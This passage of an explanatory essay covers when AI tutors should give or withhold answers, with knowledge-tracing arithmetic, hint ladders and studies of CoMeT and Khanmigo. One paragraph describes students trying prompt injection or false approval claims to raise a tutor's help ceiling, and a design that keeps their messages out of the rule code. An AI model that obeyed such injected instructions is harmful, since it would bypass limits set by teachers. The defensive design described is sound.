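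Roll and colleagues offer several explanations, and the most important here is that bad help-seeking may be a symptom of something else. A student who doesn't care about geometry will click through the hints and learn little, and making them click more slowly won't change how much they care. The Help Tutor also checked only how long a hint stayed on the screen, and a student can look at a hint for 12 seconds without thinking about it. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* adds that students may know how to use help and still prefer a correct answer now to a benefit later, as Ines seems to tonight.

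In a later review, *Help Helps, but only so Much* (2016), Aleven, Roll and colleagues say they now think hints on request matter less than they once believed, though they still recommend including them. The studies suggest that rapid clicking is a fair sign that a student is learning little, but a poor guide to the reason.

### Estimating what Ines knows

The usual way to turn past results into an estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the mid-1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four numbers for each skill:

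- K, the chance that the student knows the skill (before any practice, this is the prior);
- S, the chance of a slip, meaning an error by someone who knows the skill;
- G, the chance of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't;
- T, the chance that someone who doesn't know the skill learns it during one try.

After each step, the software revises K with Bayes' rule:

after a correct step: K′ = K(1 − S) / [K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G]

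after an error: K′ = KS / [KS + (1 − K)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the try, and predicts the next one:

new K = K′ + (1 − K′)T

chance of success = new K × (1 − S) + (1 − new K) × G

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 0.40 for Ines before she starts, with S = 0.10, G = 0.20 and T = 0.15. Then she writes 5x = 20, which is an error:

K′ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.077

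new K = 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.15 = 0.215

chance of success = 0.215 × 0.90 + 0.785 × 0.20 = 0.35

If she had got the step right, K′ would be 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, the new K would be 0.79, and her chance of success on the next try would be about 0.75.

With the illustrative values used earlier in the assistance formula, withholding the answer was the better choice when the chance of success was above 0.41. The tutor should therefore show Ines a worked answer after the error and let her try the next step alone after a correct one.

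### Why a single cut-off is fragile

That decision depends on numbers nobody knows very well. If the chance of a lucky guess is 0.30 instead of 0.20, the prediction after the error rises from 0.35 to 0.43, and the tutor should withhold the answer. Raising the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.25 has a similar effect. The 0.41 threshold is also uncertain, because it changed a lot whenever one of its assumptions changed.

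Published cut-offs for K, the chance that the student knows the skill, also vary a lot. Almeda and colleagues found values from 0.60 to 0.95 in two papers by the same research group. After a correct step, Ines's K would be 0.79, so she would need help under the 0.95 cut-off but not under the 0.60 one. When Almeda and colleagues tried cut-offs across the whole range in their genetics data, avoiding help was linked to lower scores at almost all of them, and no cut-off stood out as the point where students begin to need help.

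The estimate also leaves out most of the evidence listed at the start. In Cognitive Tutors, only the first action on a step counts, and a request for help counts the same as an error. Ines has already entered a wrong equation, so her message doesn't change the estimate. If she had solved the problem on paper and asked for the answer to check her work, K would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.22, just as if she had written 5x = 20. The calculation also doesn't distinguish 5x = 20, which comes from a misunderstanding, from 3x = 81, which is probably a typing mistake.

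A language-model tutor can read the equation and tell these apart. It could combine that reading with a running estimate of this kind, which doesn't depend on how confident or polite the student sounds. The estimate is best used as one piece of evidence that can tip a close decision.

### Predicting need from the steps themselves

A step in solving an equation is usually right or wrong, but a student writing a logic proof can take ten correct steps without getting any closer to finishing it. In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma*, Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues (2020) therefore measured how long each step took and how efficient it was, meaning how far it moved the student towards a short proof. They scored efficiency by comparing the step with the work of earlier students in the same course.

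An efficient step counts as productive, however long it takes. A slow, efficient step suggests the student is planning, so a tutor that stepped in after a fixed pause would interrupt good work. One quick, inefficient step counts as a reasonable guess. A second one straight afterwards suggests the student isn't checking whether the guesses help, and the researchers label that step "HelpNeed", meaning the student needs help.

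In one study, researchers trained a program to predict, before each step of a proof, whether the student was about to need help. When it predicted a need, the tutor showed the next useful statement without waiting for a request, and the student had to work out which earlier statements and which rule justified it. Students in the comparison group got hints only when they asked. On the final test, the students who had received unrequested hints wrote shorter proofs in less time than the comparison group.

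This result is more encouraging than the Help Tutor's because the students improved at the subject itself. The test somewhat favored the program, though, because it rewarded the short, fast proofs that the hints were meant to produce. The researchers also report less help avoidance during practice, but they measured it with the same classification that guided the hints.

The benefit may vary by student. In earlier work by the same group, unrequested hints improved the test results of students with little prior knowledge. Among students who knew more, those who used such hints more tended to do slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Alam, Maniktala and colleagues (2024) later used the predictions to time hints about what to aim for next, in *Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance*. Students with low prior proficiency needed fewer steps in their final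 proofs, and help avoidance fell among all students.

Once the tutor starts giving hints, a student can take an efficient step just by following one, which can look like skill. *Extending the Hint Factory* left hint use out of the prediction, and *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022) describes a new version that includes it. Any tutor needs a similar correction. If Ines writes 3x = 18 after reading the hint "subtract 2 from both sides", the tutor has very little evidence about whether she could have done it alone.

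### Practice that goes nowhere

Joseph Beck and Yue Gong used the term "wheel-spinning" for practising a skill repeatedly without mastering it. According to Maniktala and colleagues, Beck and Gong counted students as wheel-spinning if they failed to reach mastery, set at three correct problems, within ten attempts. *Avoiding Help Avoidance* (2020) reports that, in Beck and Gong's study of two mathematics programs, ASSISTments and an algebra tutor, students who hadn't mastered a skill in a reasonable time were likely to keep struggling and never master it. Beck and Gong also linked wheel-spinning to disengagement and gaming the system, so a student who seems lazy may have tried hard on earlier problems.

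*Ten Years of Research on Intelligent Educational Games* (2018) cites a study which found that up to 10% of students practising a given skill were wheel-spinning. In a class of thirty, that would be as many as three students for whom another hint is probably a waste of time.

Knowledge tracing can easily miss them because it includes some chance of learning at every try, however many have failed. With the numbers used for Ines, that chance is 15%, so her predicted chance of success is 0.35 after one error and still about 0.32 after ten in a row. If the tutor also expects her to copy any worked answer, which lowered the cut-off to 0.10, it will keep making her try indefinitely.

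A plain count of failed problems avoids this. One of the mathematics programs in *Ten Years of Research* detects most wheel-spinning students and stops the exercise, and it can send a student back to an easier skill that the current one depends on. When a wheel-spinning student asks for the answer, the tutor should take the request as a sign that the practice isn't working, which neither the answer alone nor another hint will fix.

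### What students say they want and what they ask for

The older systems recorded clicks, but students tell a chatbot what they want in their own words, and researchers have begun to compare those words with what students do. In Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, 112 ninth-graders at three German academic secondary schools used a language model to prepare for a mathematics test. Before starting, they chose their aims from a list. They had no set problem to solve, so they decided for themselves what to ask.

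They asked how to do something in 28% of their requests, about concepts in 26%, for an answer in 24% and for the model to check something in 22%. The share of requests for an answer might well be higher for homework, where students have a worksheet to finish.

The students' stated aims were almost no guide to these requests. Aims and requests matched 32.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% expected by chance. *Regulating the AI Tutor*, an earlier analysis of 98 students, probably including many of the same ones, found one exception. Students who said they just wanted the final solutions asked for finished work in 46% of their requests, compared with 19% for the others. However, there were at most about a dozen of these students, and the researchers had not yet checked the AI's sorting of the messages against human judgment. It still makes sense to believe a student who admits to wanting the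 answer more readily than one who claims to want to understand, because students think they are supposed to say they want to understand.

In the study of 112 students, requests shifted on average from understanding towards answers and checking as the session went on. Among the 89 students with enough data, those whose requests shifted towards understanding instead did better on a later test without AI, even after accounting for their earlier scores. The overall share of each kind of request did not detectably improve the prediction of test scores.

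This is a correlation from one session, and students who were starting to understand the topic may have asked better questions as a result. The study also required each student to send at least six relevant messages, and students averaged about eight, so some of the later messages may have been filler. Even so, a tutor has some reason to treat a fourth consecutive request for an answer differently from a first.

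The requests were hard to classify. When two trained people sorted the same messages by the type of help requested, their agreement was initially only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers tightened the definitions, a language model reached 0.65 agreement with an expert. This rose to 0.84 when the model only had to separate requests for understanding from requests for answers or checking. A tutor can therefore make that broad distinction fairly reliably, but it shouldn't rely heavily on its ability to tell "give me the answer" from "confirm my answer".

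What students ask for also depends on the subject. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,290 messages from 71 students in a beginners' programming course in Japan. Two-thirds were about finding or fixing errors. Only 8.5% asked the model to write code from a description, but another 21% pasted in broken code and asked for a correction, which is also a way to get a finished answer.

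More than half of the sessions in that course consisted of a single request, so a tutor will often have no chance to learn a student's intentions gradually.

### Four learners and one sentence

Each of the learners in this table types "just tell me the answer" under 2 + 3x = 20. The details are invented.

| The learner | What the tutor sees | Who else could leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Is stuck | Two different wrong equations, four minutes apart, and a hint open for half a minute | Someone who guessed twice and answered the phone in between |
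| Is in a hurry | Five correct answers at a minute each, then one error and an instant request | Someone whose method worked until this type of equation |
| Is checking | Nothing entered, because the work is on paper | Someone avoiding the work, or a beginner with no idea how to start |
| Is avoiding the work | Nothing entered on the last three problems, and a request within seconds each time | Someone who missed the lesson and knows it |

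A request for the answer is hardest to interpret when the learner has entered nothing. A learner who is checking their work should get the answer at once, and a beginner needs a worked example. Only a learner who is avoiding the work would gain much from being asked to try first, so a rule such as "no attempt, no help" is wrong for the other two.

The labels can also overlap. Ines is in a hurry, but she also has a misunderstanding that would remain even if she had all evening.

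### When one question is worth asking

When the record is ambiguous, the tutor can ask the student. *Regulating the AI Tutor* remarks that human tutors usually clarify a vague or premature question, while general-purpose language models answer it anyway. But asking takes time, and a tired student may see the question as another refusal.

The illustrative numbers behind the assistance formula give a rough estimate of how long a tutor should spend finding out why a student is asking for the answer. Suppose Ines either made a careless slip, in which case she has a 90% chance of finding the step alone, or never learned the method, in which case she has a 10% chance. If the two are equally likely and the tutor doesn't know which is true, its best choice is to let her try, which yields 3.25 units of learning per minute. If it knew, it would let her try after a slip and show her a worked answer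 otherwise, which yields about 4.9 units per minute. A question that reveals which is true is therefore worth asking if it takes less than about 40 seconds.

If the tutor is 90% sure that it was a slip, the same question is worth only about 8 seconds, which is barely enough time to read it. If the tutor is 90% sure that she doesn't know the method, the figure is about 14 seconds. These figures assume an honest, clear reply and leave out any annoyance, so the real limits are lower. A tutor should ask only when it is unsure and the reply could change what it does.

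When the tutor asks a clarifying question, it should ask for a fact or a piece of work. "Do you want to learn this or just finish?" encourages learners to give the answer that sounds good, and stated aims predicted very little in the German study. "Did you get an answer on paper?" takes one word to answer and identifies learners who want to check their work. "Have you done equations like this in class?" distinguishes beginners from learners who are avoiding the work, if they answer truthfully. After repeated requests for answers, Abdelghani and colleagues suggest asking students to explain their reasoning so far or say what is unclear. They present this as an idea to test, and none of the studies above measured whether a clarifying question improves learning.

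The tutor already has Ines's wrong equation and a good idea of where it came from. Asking "How did you get from 2 + 3x to 5x?" might help her notice the mistake, but the tutor would learn little from her answer. The tutor can't tell from the equation whether she has been taught to subtract from both sides. If her earlier work doesn't show this either, it is the one thing worth asking about, provided the tutor then checks that her reply settles it.

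## How much help to give, and when to release the answer

Suppose Ines replies that her class has covered subtracting from both sides. Besides telling her "x = 6" or refusing, the tutor can give her a little help, see what she does with it, and then give more or less.

### A hint ladder with eight levels

Pisan's programming tutor numbers its levels of help from 0 to 7. The examples here apply them to Ines's equation instead of a program.

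| Level | What the tutor may do | For 2 + 3x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "This one catches a lot of people." |
| 1 | Restate or clarify the problem | "You want the x that makes 2 + 3x equal 20." |
| 2 | Point to the relevant concept | "Look at the order of operations." |
| 3 | Ask a leading question about the next step | "What could you do to both sides to get 3x alone?" |
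| 4 | Describe the approach in words | "Remove the number that stands by itself, then undo the multiplication." |
| 5 | Work through a different problem | "4 + 5x = 19, so 5x = 15, so x = 3." |
| 6 | Give the solution with key parts blank | "3x = 20 − __, so x = __ ÷ 3." |
| 7 | Show the full solution | "3x = 18, so x = 6." |

The levels run from least to most revealing, but a more revealing level isn't always more useful. Ines might fill in the blanks at level 6 without seeing why the 2 has to go first. The worked example at level 5 reveals less of her own solution but shows her the whole method.

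A tutor can also give more help than a low level allows without giving any part of the solution. After Pisan stopped the tutor from writing code at low levels, it still told a scripted student exactly what the bug was in further test runs. The revised instructions for low levels let it point to an area and ask one question, but not name the mistake. By that standard, "The 3 multiplies the x, so you can't add it to the 2" is too much help at level 2 or 3.

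### How the tutor sets a ceiling

Before each reply, the tutor works out a ceiling, which is the highest level it may use. Ordinary program code does this, not a language model, and it follows fixed rules:

- The less a student has mastered, the higher the ceiling. If a question involves several skills, the weakest one counts.
- A student who shows broken code and asks for help gets a ceiling of at least 4, since even someone who knows the concept can get stuck on a bug.
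- An instructor can raise the ceiling to full solutions, except during an exam on the material, when it drops to almost no help.
- A restriction for bad conduct overrides everything else.

Suppose weak mastery allows help up to level 5 and strong mastery only up to level 2. After Ines's error, the knowledge-tracing estimate put her chance of knowing the skill at about 0.2, so the tutor could show her a worked example. If she had solved nine equations in a row, the tutor could only have pointed her to a concept until she showed a wrong attempt, which would have raised the ceiling to level 4. In either case, her teacher could raise the ceiling to level 7.

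The tutor can start with less help than the ceiling allows. A separate program strips out solution code, and a second language model checks whether risky replies exceed the ceiling. The finished system met Pisan's acceptance criteria with scripted students, but no one has yet tested whether real students learn more with it.

### Keeping the learner's words out of the ceiling

Pisan keeps student messages away from the code that sets the ceiling on help. A student may claim that a teaching assistant has approved full solutions, or try a prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model. Neither can raise the ceiling, because it depends on records the student can't edit. A blunt demand for the answer doesn't lower it either, so frustrated students don't lose help for being rude. The developer can also test fixed rules far more thoroughly than a model's judgment of a conversation.

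The separation isn't complete, because a small language model first labels each message, and its label for "contains a code attempt" affects the ceiling. A student could paste in junk code to reach level 4, but would get only a description in words.

The drawback is that the ceiling doesn't account for anything a student knows that isn't in the records. If Ines types that she missed the lesson, or that she is in tears, the ceiling doesn't change. The ceiling is also too low for a strong student who wants to check an answer, because it falls as mastery rises. Pisan's tutor can still help such a student by running their code against tests and reporting the result, and an algebra tutor could check a number just as easily.

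One compromise would be to let a message raise the ceiling by a level or two during practice, but never during an exam. A student who lies to get a worked example of 4 + 5x = 19 does little harm and may learn something.

### More help after failure, less after success

Failing lowers Ines's estimated mastery, which may raise her ceiling, but none of these rules directly adjusts the help when a hint doesn't work. The idea that a tutor should make this adjustment comes from research on adults teaching young children. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) described how a tutor helped children with a construction task, and called this support scaffolding. The adult helps with what the child can't yet do alone, and withdraws that help as the child improves. This work led to a rule known as contingent support, in which the tutor gives more help after a failure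 and less after a success.

The evidence for the rule is weaker than its fame suggests. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* describes a 1978 experiment in which 32 children learned a wooden construction task by one of four methods. The eight who got contingent support did far better than the rest, but the reported effects, from about three to nearly six standard deviations, are hard to believe for any teaching method.

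Nienke Smit and colleagues repeated the experiment with 285 children in a study published in 2025. Children whose tutors followed the rule did no better than children whose tutors demonstrated the task, explained it in words, or alternated between giving very little help and a lot. The tutors followed the rule about 69% of the time, almost the same as in 1978, so a failure to follow it as closely doesn't explain why the benefit disappeared.

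This counts strongly against the rule as the 1978 researchers defined it. It may be less relevant to a teenager doing algebra, because the children were around three years old and Smit told Hendrick that many lost attention. The rule also leaves a lot open, including whether a child who hasn't started has failed and how long the tutor should wait before stepping in. Some children asked for more help straight after getting some, because they wanted to finish quickly while the tutor wanted them to be independent. Ines and her tutor have the same conflicting goals.

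Smit wants teachers to keep scaffolding. She advises them to put up with the discomfort of watching a child struggle, but to stay and keep paying attention.

### When another question doesn't help

Developers can instruct a language-model tutor to give more help each time a student fails, but the tutor may not do so consistently. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor at a US university. The tutor had instructions never to solve the problem and to give increasingly specific hints after wrong answers, as well as a script of four questions to work through.

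The researchers used a language model, which they checked against human coders, to find 6,630 messages in which a student made an error, expressed doubt or asked for help. They counted a recovery if the student's next message was completely correct. Students recovered 39.7% of the time after the first message in a run of such messages, but only 18.8% of the time after the sixth or later.

Questions worked best at the start. After adjusting for the kind of difficulty, Ahtisham and colleagues linked a scripted question to a recovery rate 20 percentage points higher at the first sign of trouble, but only 3 points higher by the fourth message. The advantage from addressing the student's error grew from 5 points to 12. When a scripted question failed, 28.1% of students recovered on the next message if the tutor asked another, compared with 39.8% if the tutor addressed the error instead.

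A fifth of the sessions ended before the student had carried out any of the solution. When these students got as far as planning a strategy, 60% of their next turns went back to the underlying concepts, compared with 18% for students who got further. The tutor's script controlled the topic, so it was part of the reason these students kept returning to concepts.

Nobody assigned the tutor's replies at random, and students who were still stuck after five messages probably had harder problems or weaker knowledge. The measure also favours questions, since a student who has just received an answer may have nothing left to get right in the next message. The study is a good reason to change the kind of help after a question fails, but designers can't use it to decide how many questions to allow.

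A smaller comparison by Ahtisham and colleagues shows why tutors get into such loops. They had a newer language model reply to 150 of the difficult moments. When told only to respond as a tutor, it gave a direct answer in 50.7% of its replies. When also told to guide students and not give the answer, it asked a follow-up question in every reply. The added instruction didn't cover what to do when a student can't answer the model's question. The chemistry tutor's replies were far more varied, but it ran on a different model, so its longer instructions may not be the only reason.

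### CoMeT's rules

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, describe a Python tutor called CoMeT that has a rule for that situation. The designers first divide each task into decision points, the choices on which the program depends. The tutor then works on one open decision at a time:

1. It names the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer.
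2. It asks the same question again with a specific hint.
3. It reasons through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the learner to apply it to the task.
4. It makes that one decision itself, gives the reason, and continues from there.

CoMeT keeps track of which decisions the learner has settled and, separately, of its current level of help, r. The level changes like this:

next r = 1, if the learner used the help

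next r = r + 1, if the tutor gave help and the learner didn't use it

next r = r, otherwise

The two records are separate because a learner can use a hint well without yet settling the decision. The drop straight back to level 1 is unusual. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) reports a study of 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 who used an algebra tutor based on contingent support. According to Hou and colleagues, that tutor moved down only one level after a correct step.

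CoMeT counts requests for help and requests for finished code together, so a learner can't restart the ladder by asking in a different way. It answers questions with simple answers, such as how to print a number, and doesn't count them. Once CoMeT has made a decision itself, it never asks the learner about that decision again, because doing so would make its questions look like a formality.

CoMeT supplements the ladder with a safety floor. If a learner says they are giving up, it gives them the current decision at once. It also does so after a set number of rounds of help in the same phase of the task, or one round sooner if the learner shows signs of distress.

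Hou and colleagues write that their tutor gives in after three requests, but in the instructions they print for the individual levels, it gives in after two.

### A bus fare, level by level

One of CoMeT's tasks is to write a program that calculates a bus fare. Passengers under 13 or aged 60 and over pay $0.60. Everyone else pays $1.40, plus $0.30 for travel before 9am or from 5pm onward. A stored-value card takes $0.20 off.

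Tomas, an invented learner who is new to Python, reads the task and types "just write it". The tutor can't write the program without deciding what happens at exactly 9:00, so it starts at level 1 and asks, "Which fare applies to an adult who boards at exactly 9:00? Look at the words 'before 9am'." Tomas says he doesn't care.

He hasn't used the help, so the tutor moves to level 2 and narrows the question: "The program gets the number 9. Is 9 smaller than 9?" Instead of answering, he asks how to let the user type in the hour in Python. That has a simple answer, so the tutor shows him the command and stays at level 2. Then he returns to the 9:00 question and says he has no idea.

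At level 3 the tutor uses a parallel case: "A museum is free before noon. Someone who arrives at noon pays, because noon isn't before noon. What does that mean for your bus?" Tomas writes "please just do it". The tutor has now asked three times, so it makes this one decision for him: "I'll treat 9:00 as off-peak, because 'before 9am' doesn't include it."

"Oh, so hour < 9," Tomas replies. That counts as using the help, so the tutor returns to level 1 for the next decision and asks what "under 13" means for someone who is exactly 13. He says that a 13-year-old pays $1.40, which settles the age rule after one question. When no decisions are left, the tutor writes the program with his rule for age and its own rule for 9:00. If he had typed "I give up" after the second question, the floor would have required the tutor to give him the 9:00 decision immediately.

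CoMeT allows the same number of asks for every decision, even when one matters more than another. In this example, none of the three tests uses 9:00, so a program with the wrong rule for that time would still pass. The tests do catch the more serious mistake of adding the peak charge before checking the passenger's age, which makes a ten-year-old pay $0.90 instead of $0.60 at 8am. A designer could save the learner's patience by asking three times about the order of the steps and only once about 9:00.

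### How 131 adults got on with three tutors

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors running on the same language model. One gave answers and wrote code on request. The other only asked questions, apart from the same safety floor. Each of the 131 adults did three Python tasks, one with each tutor, and the order of the tutors varied. More than half had less than a year of Python experience.

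| | Answering tutor | CoMeT | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Effort on how to solve the task (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Messages from the learner | 5.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 50.4% | 23.7% |
| Sessions where the tutor put a plan or code in the workspace | 23.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
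| Sessions with signs of distress | 0.8% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Sessions where the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 6.1% | 16.0% |

Learners reported more effort with CoMeT than with the answering tutor, and about as much as with the question-only tutor. CoMeT frustrated them more than the answering tutor did, but slightly less than the question-only tutor did. The difference between CoMeT and the question-only tutor disappeared when learners had to name the most frustrating of the three, with 40 choosing CoMeT, 40 the question-only tutor, and 18 the answering tutor.

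The requests to build are a good sign for CoMeT. Learners asked the question-only tutor for finished work half as often, presumably because they learned that it wouldn't provide it. They kept asking CoMeT, which often did the work once they had made the decisions. Learners also reported understanding their final program better with CoMeT than with the question-only tutor (3.66 against 3.40), but not significantly better than with the answering tutor (3.47).

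CoMeT's figure of 6.1% doesn't mean that 94% of learners wrote their own code, because "surrendered" doesn't mean the same thing for all three tutors. For the answering tutor, it means that the tutor produced the complete program. For CoMeT and the question-only tutor, it means that the safety floor opened, although Hou and colleagues say the floor gives away only the current decision. CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did (0.89 per session, compared with 0.84). The fair comparison is with the question-only tutor, which had the same safety floor and opened it more than twice as often.

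None of these results measure learning, because participants worked in a single sitting and took no test without a tutor, then or later. The analysis also leaves out the 30 of 162 participants who didn't pass all three tasks. If some of them quit because of a particular tutor, that tutor's results look better than they should. Learners also sent more than three times as many messages with CoMeT as with the answering tutor, and only a later test without a tutor could show whether the extra work helped them learn.

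### How a tutor can tell that its help worked

CoMeT reduces its help once the learner has used what it gave, so it needs a way to recognise when that has happened. The researchers could classify 515 of the occasions on which it reduced help, and only 282 of those followed an answer to CoMeT's question. On most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program without comment. Some learners just said that everything was fine.

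Hou and colleagues then measured what share of the decisions still open CoMeT later had to make. The share was 30.3% after the learner gave a full explanation, 25.9% after a pasted plan or program, and 20.4% after a bare "it's fine". It was 65.0% when the learner had written sensibly about a different decision.

Whether a student's reply addresses the right step therefore seems to matter more than how detailed it is. If the tutor asks Ines what the 3 does to the x and she types "times", it can give less help, but it probably shouldn't if she writes three careful sentences about dividing by 5. CoMeT's check did the reverse in unclear cases, because it treated a long message as a sign of engagement.

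The 65.0% comes from only 20 decisions. If we count every kind of off-target reply, the rates are 40.3% and 28.8%, a smaller gap that could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 percentage points. The low figure for "it's fine" may also be misleading, since a learner who says that and moves on gives the tutor fewer chances to step in. That figure is therefore weak evidence that such learners understand more than those who explain themselves.

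The same records give a rough idea of when to stop asking. Learners used the help after 37.0% of first asks, 27.5% of second asks and 21.8% of third asks. At those rates, about 64% of learners would have responded usefully by the third ask. A fourth ask would probably help fewer than one in five of the remaining learners.

### Hints for facts

There is less to hint at when the answer is a single word than in a programming task, which gives a learner something to reason about at every level. In *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, Jangra and Muresan (2025) gave 41 adults 30 short science questions. The first ten came without hints. For another ten, people could ask for up to four hints that a language model had written in advance, and for the remaining ten, the model adapted each hint to their wrong answers.

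People averaged 6.36 correct answers out of 10 without hints, 7.61 with fixed hints and 7.88 with adaptive ones. The block without hints always came first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. After a wrong answer, people got the next attempt right 31% of the time with an adaptive hint and 24% with a fixed one. But they also said that adaptive hints gave the answer away slightly more often (18% against 15%), and there was no later test of what they remembered.

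One adaptive hint described a medicine that starts with "a" and is often used for headaches. That helps someone guess "aspirin" without teaching them anything about it. When people asked for hints, they went through all four about a third of the time. Some said hints were useless when they had a word on the tip of their tongue, or when they didn't know the words in the question.

When a question asked for the name of the energy needed to remove an electron from an atom, one hint repeated the question and another gave away the word "ionization". There isn't much a tutor can say between those two, which is a good argument for not using a ladder of hints for such a question.

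### When to answer at once

A tutor should therefore give plain facts immediately if the learner has no way to work them out. Nobody can deduce the name "ionization energy", so withholding it only delays the chemistry. A learner who has already studied the term and is revising for a test should try to recall it first, because recall is what they are practicing. Even then, one try is usually enough before the tutor gives the term and asks for it again later.

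The tutor should treat conventions the same way, because they are agreements that a learner can't discover by thinking harder. For example, 3x means 3 times x, and multiplication comes before addition. If Ines has never learned these conventions, the tutor should state them and let her solve the equation. If she has learned them and forgotten, putting x = 4 back into the equation may remind her. CoMeT's policy of answering simple questions without counting them makes sense for the same reason.

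A learner who has finished a problem and wants to check the result should get a straight answer too. She has already done the work, so the answer can't replace it, and a delay might let her repeat a mistake on the next problems. If she sends one number after another, the tutor can ask to see a line of working. CoMeT makes another exception in the last phase of each task, when its tutors don't say whether the program is correct until the learner has judged it, because judging one's own work is part of what the task teaches.

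Distress is a reason to release at least the current step, since a learner who is crying over an equation is unlikely to learn much from another hint. Hou and colleagues argue that a tutor should release the answer when learners say they are giving up, not merely when they are frustrated, because otherwise those who most need the practice would avoid it. They also admit that their records can't show whether learners are really giving up or only saying so to get the answer. That caution suits an experiment better than an evening of tutoring a fourteen-year-old like Ines. If she is pretending, the tutor has solved one equation for her and can return to the skill tomorrow, but if she is really giving up, another question could make her decide she can't do maths. If the trouble doesn't seem to be about algebra, the tutor should drop the lesson and encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts.

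Accessibility needs are a reason to drop any difficulty that isn't part of the lesson. A blind student who asks what a graph shows needs the values her classmates can see, even if reading them would be the first step for everyone else. A student with dyslexia may find four short hints harder than one complete explanation, and a student who types slowly and painfully shouldn't have to enter an attempt before getting help.

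The tutor can't reliably infer such needs from a chat, and learners shouldn't have to explain them in every session. A setting that the learner or school chooses once would solve both problems. It would also fit a system like Pisan's, where the code that sets the ceiling could read the setting without reading any messages.

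## What learners do when a tutor holds back

A hint ladder helps only learners who stay for the next hint. Ines can type "idk" until the tutor gives her the answer, guess numbers until one works, or close the tab and paste the whole sheet into another chatbot. If she does any of these things, she will probably write 9x = 15 on the next problem, even if the designer chose the levels of help carefully.

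### Two years with a tutor one click away

The longest record of what students do comes from a school trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, which asks guiding questions and doesn't supply answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the trial, which took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

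Over a school year, the grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations more than the others. The difference was 0.08 in the second year, when students practised more, but the first year's effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd.

Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice with Khanmigo added about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of practice without it found 0.005 per hour on average, and 0.009 in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. The true value with Khanmigo could be anywhere from zero to about 0.015, so the tutor may have added to the gains.

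Khanmigo had few opportunities to give or withhold answers. The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Clicks on ready-made prompts counted as messages.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
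|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a ready-made prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short replies are hard to judge. A student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible, or may simply be answering the question. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

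### Why so few students asked for help

Oreopoulos and Low think the pattern fits some familiar habits: people put off effort that benefits them only later, stick to routines and avoid asking for help. The trial didn't test any of these explanations. The researchers also attribute the thin dialogue less to a defect in the tutor than to students' lack of interest in learning, which goes further than their evidence. No student had a version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so nobody can tell whether students stayed away because it withheld them. The withholding annoyed at least one student, who, in the researchers' paraphrase, demanded the answer because the problem was already wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

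Having to click to open the chat was probably not the main obstacle to students using it. For most of the trial, students had to open the chat themselves, but in late January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often or how much students wrote. This is only a before-and-after comparison, because everyone got the change at once.

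In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo and says the organisation had noticed this too. Khan Academy has rebuilt the classroom version so that Khanmigo is part of the practice and students don't have to open it. All its partner districts are due to use the new version this school year. The redesign came after the trial's last sessions, so the trial can't show whether it works.

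Khan prefers to judge the trial by another figure, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, and describes it as the result for students who stayed in the remedial programme throughout the second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by scaling up the effect on everyone assigned to Khan Academy, because students spent only 61% of the time in the programme on average. They didn't separately measure the students who stayed. If students who left early kept some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high. The figure also combines the effects of the practice and the tutor, so it isn't evidence that Khanmigo in particular helped.

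### A button that shows the solution

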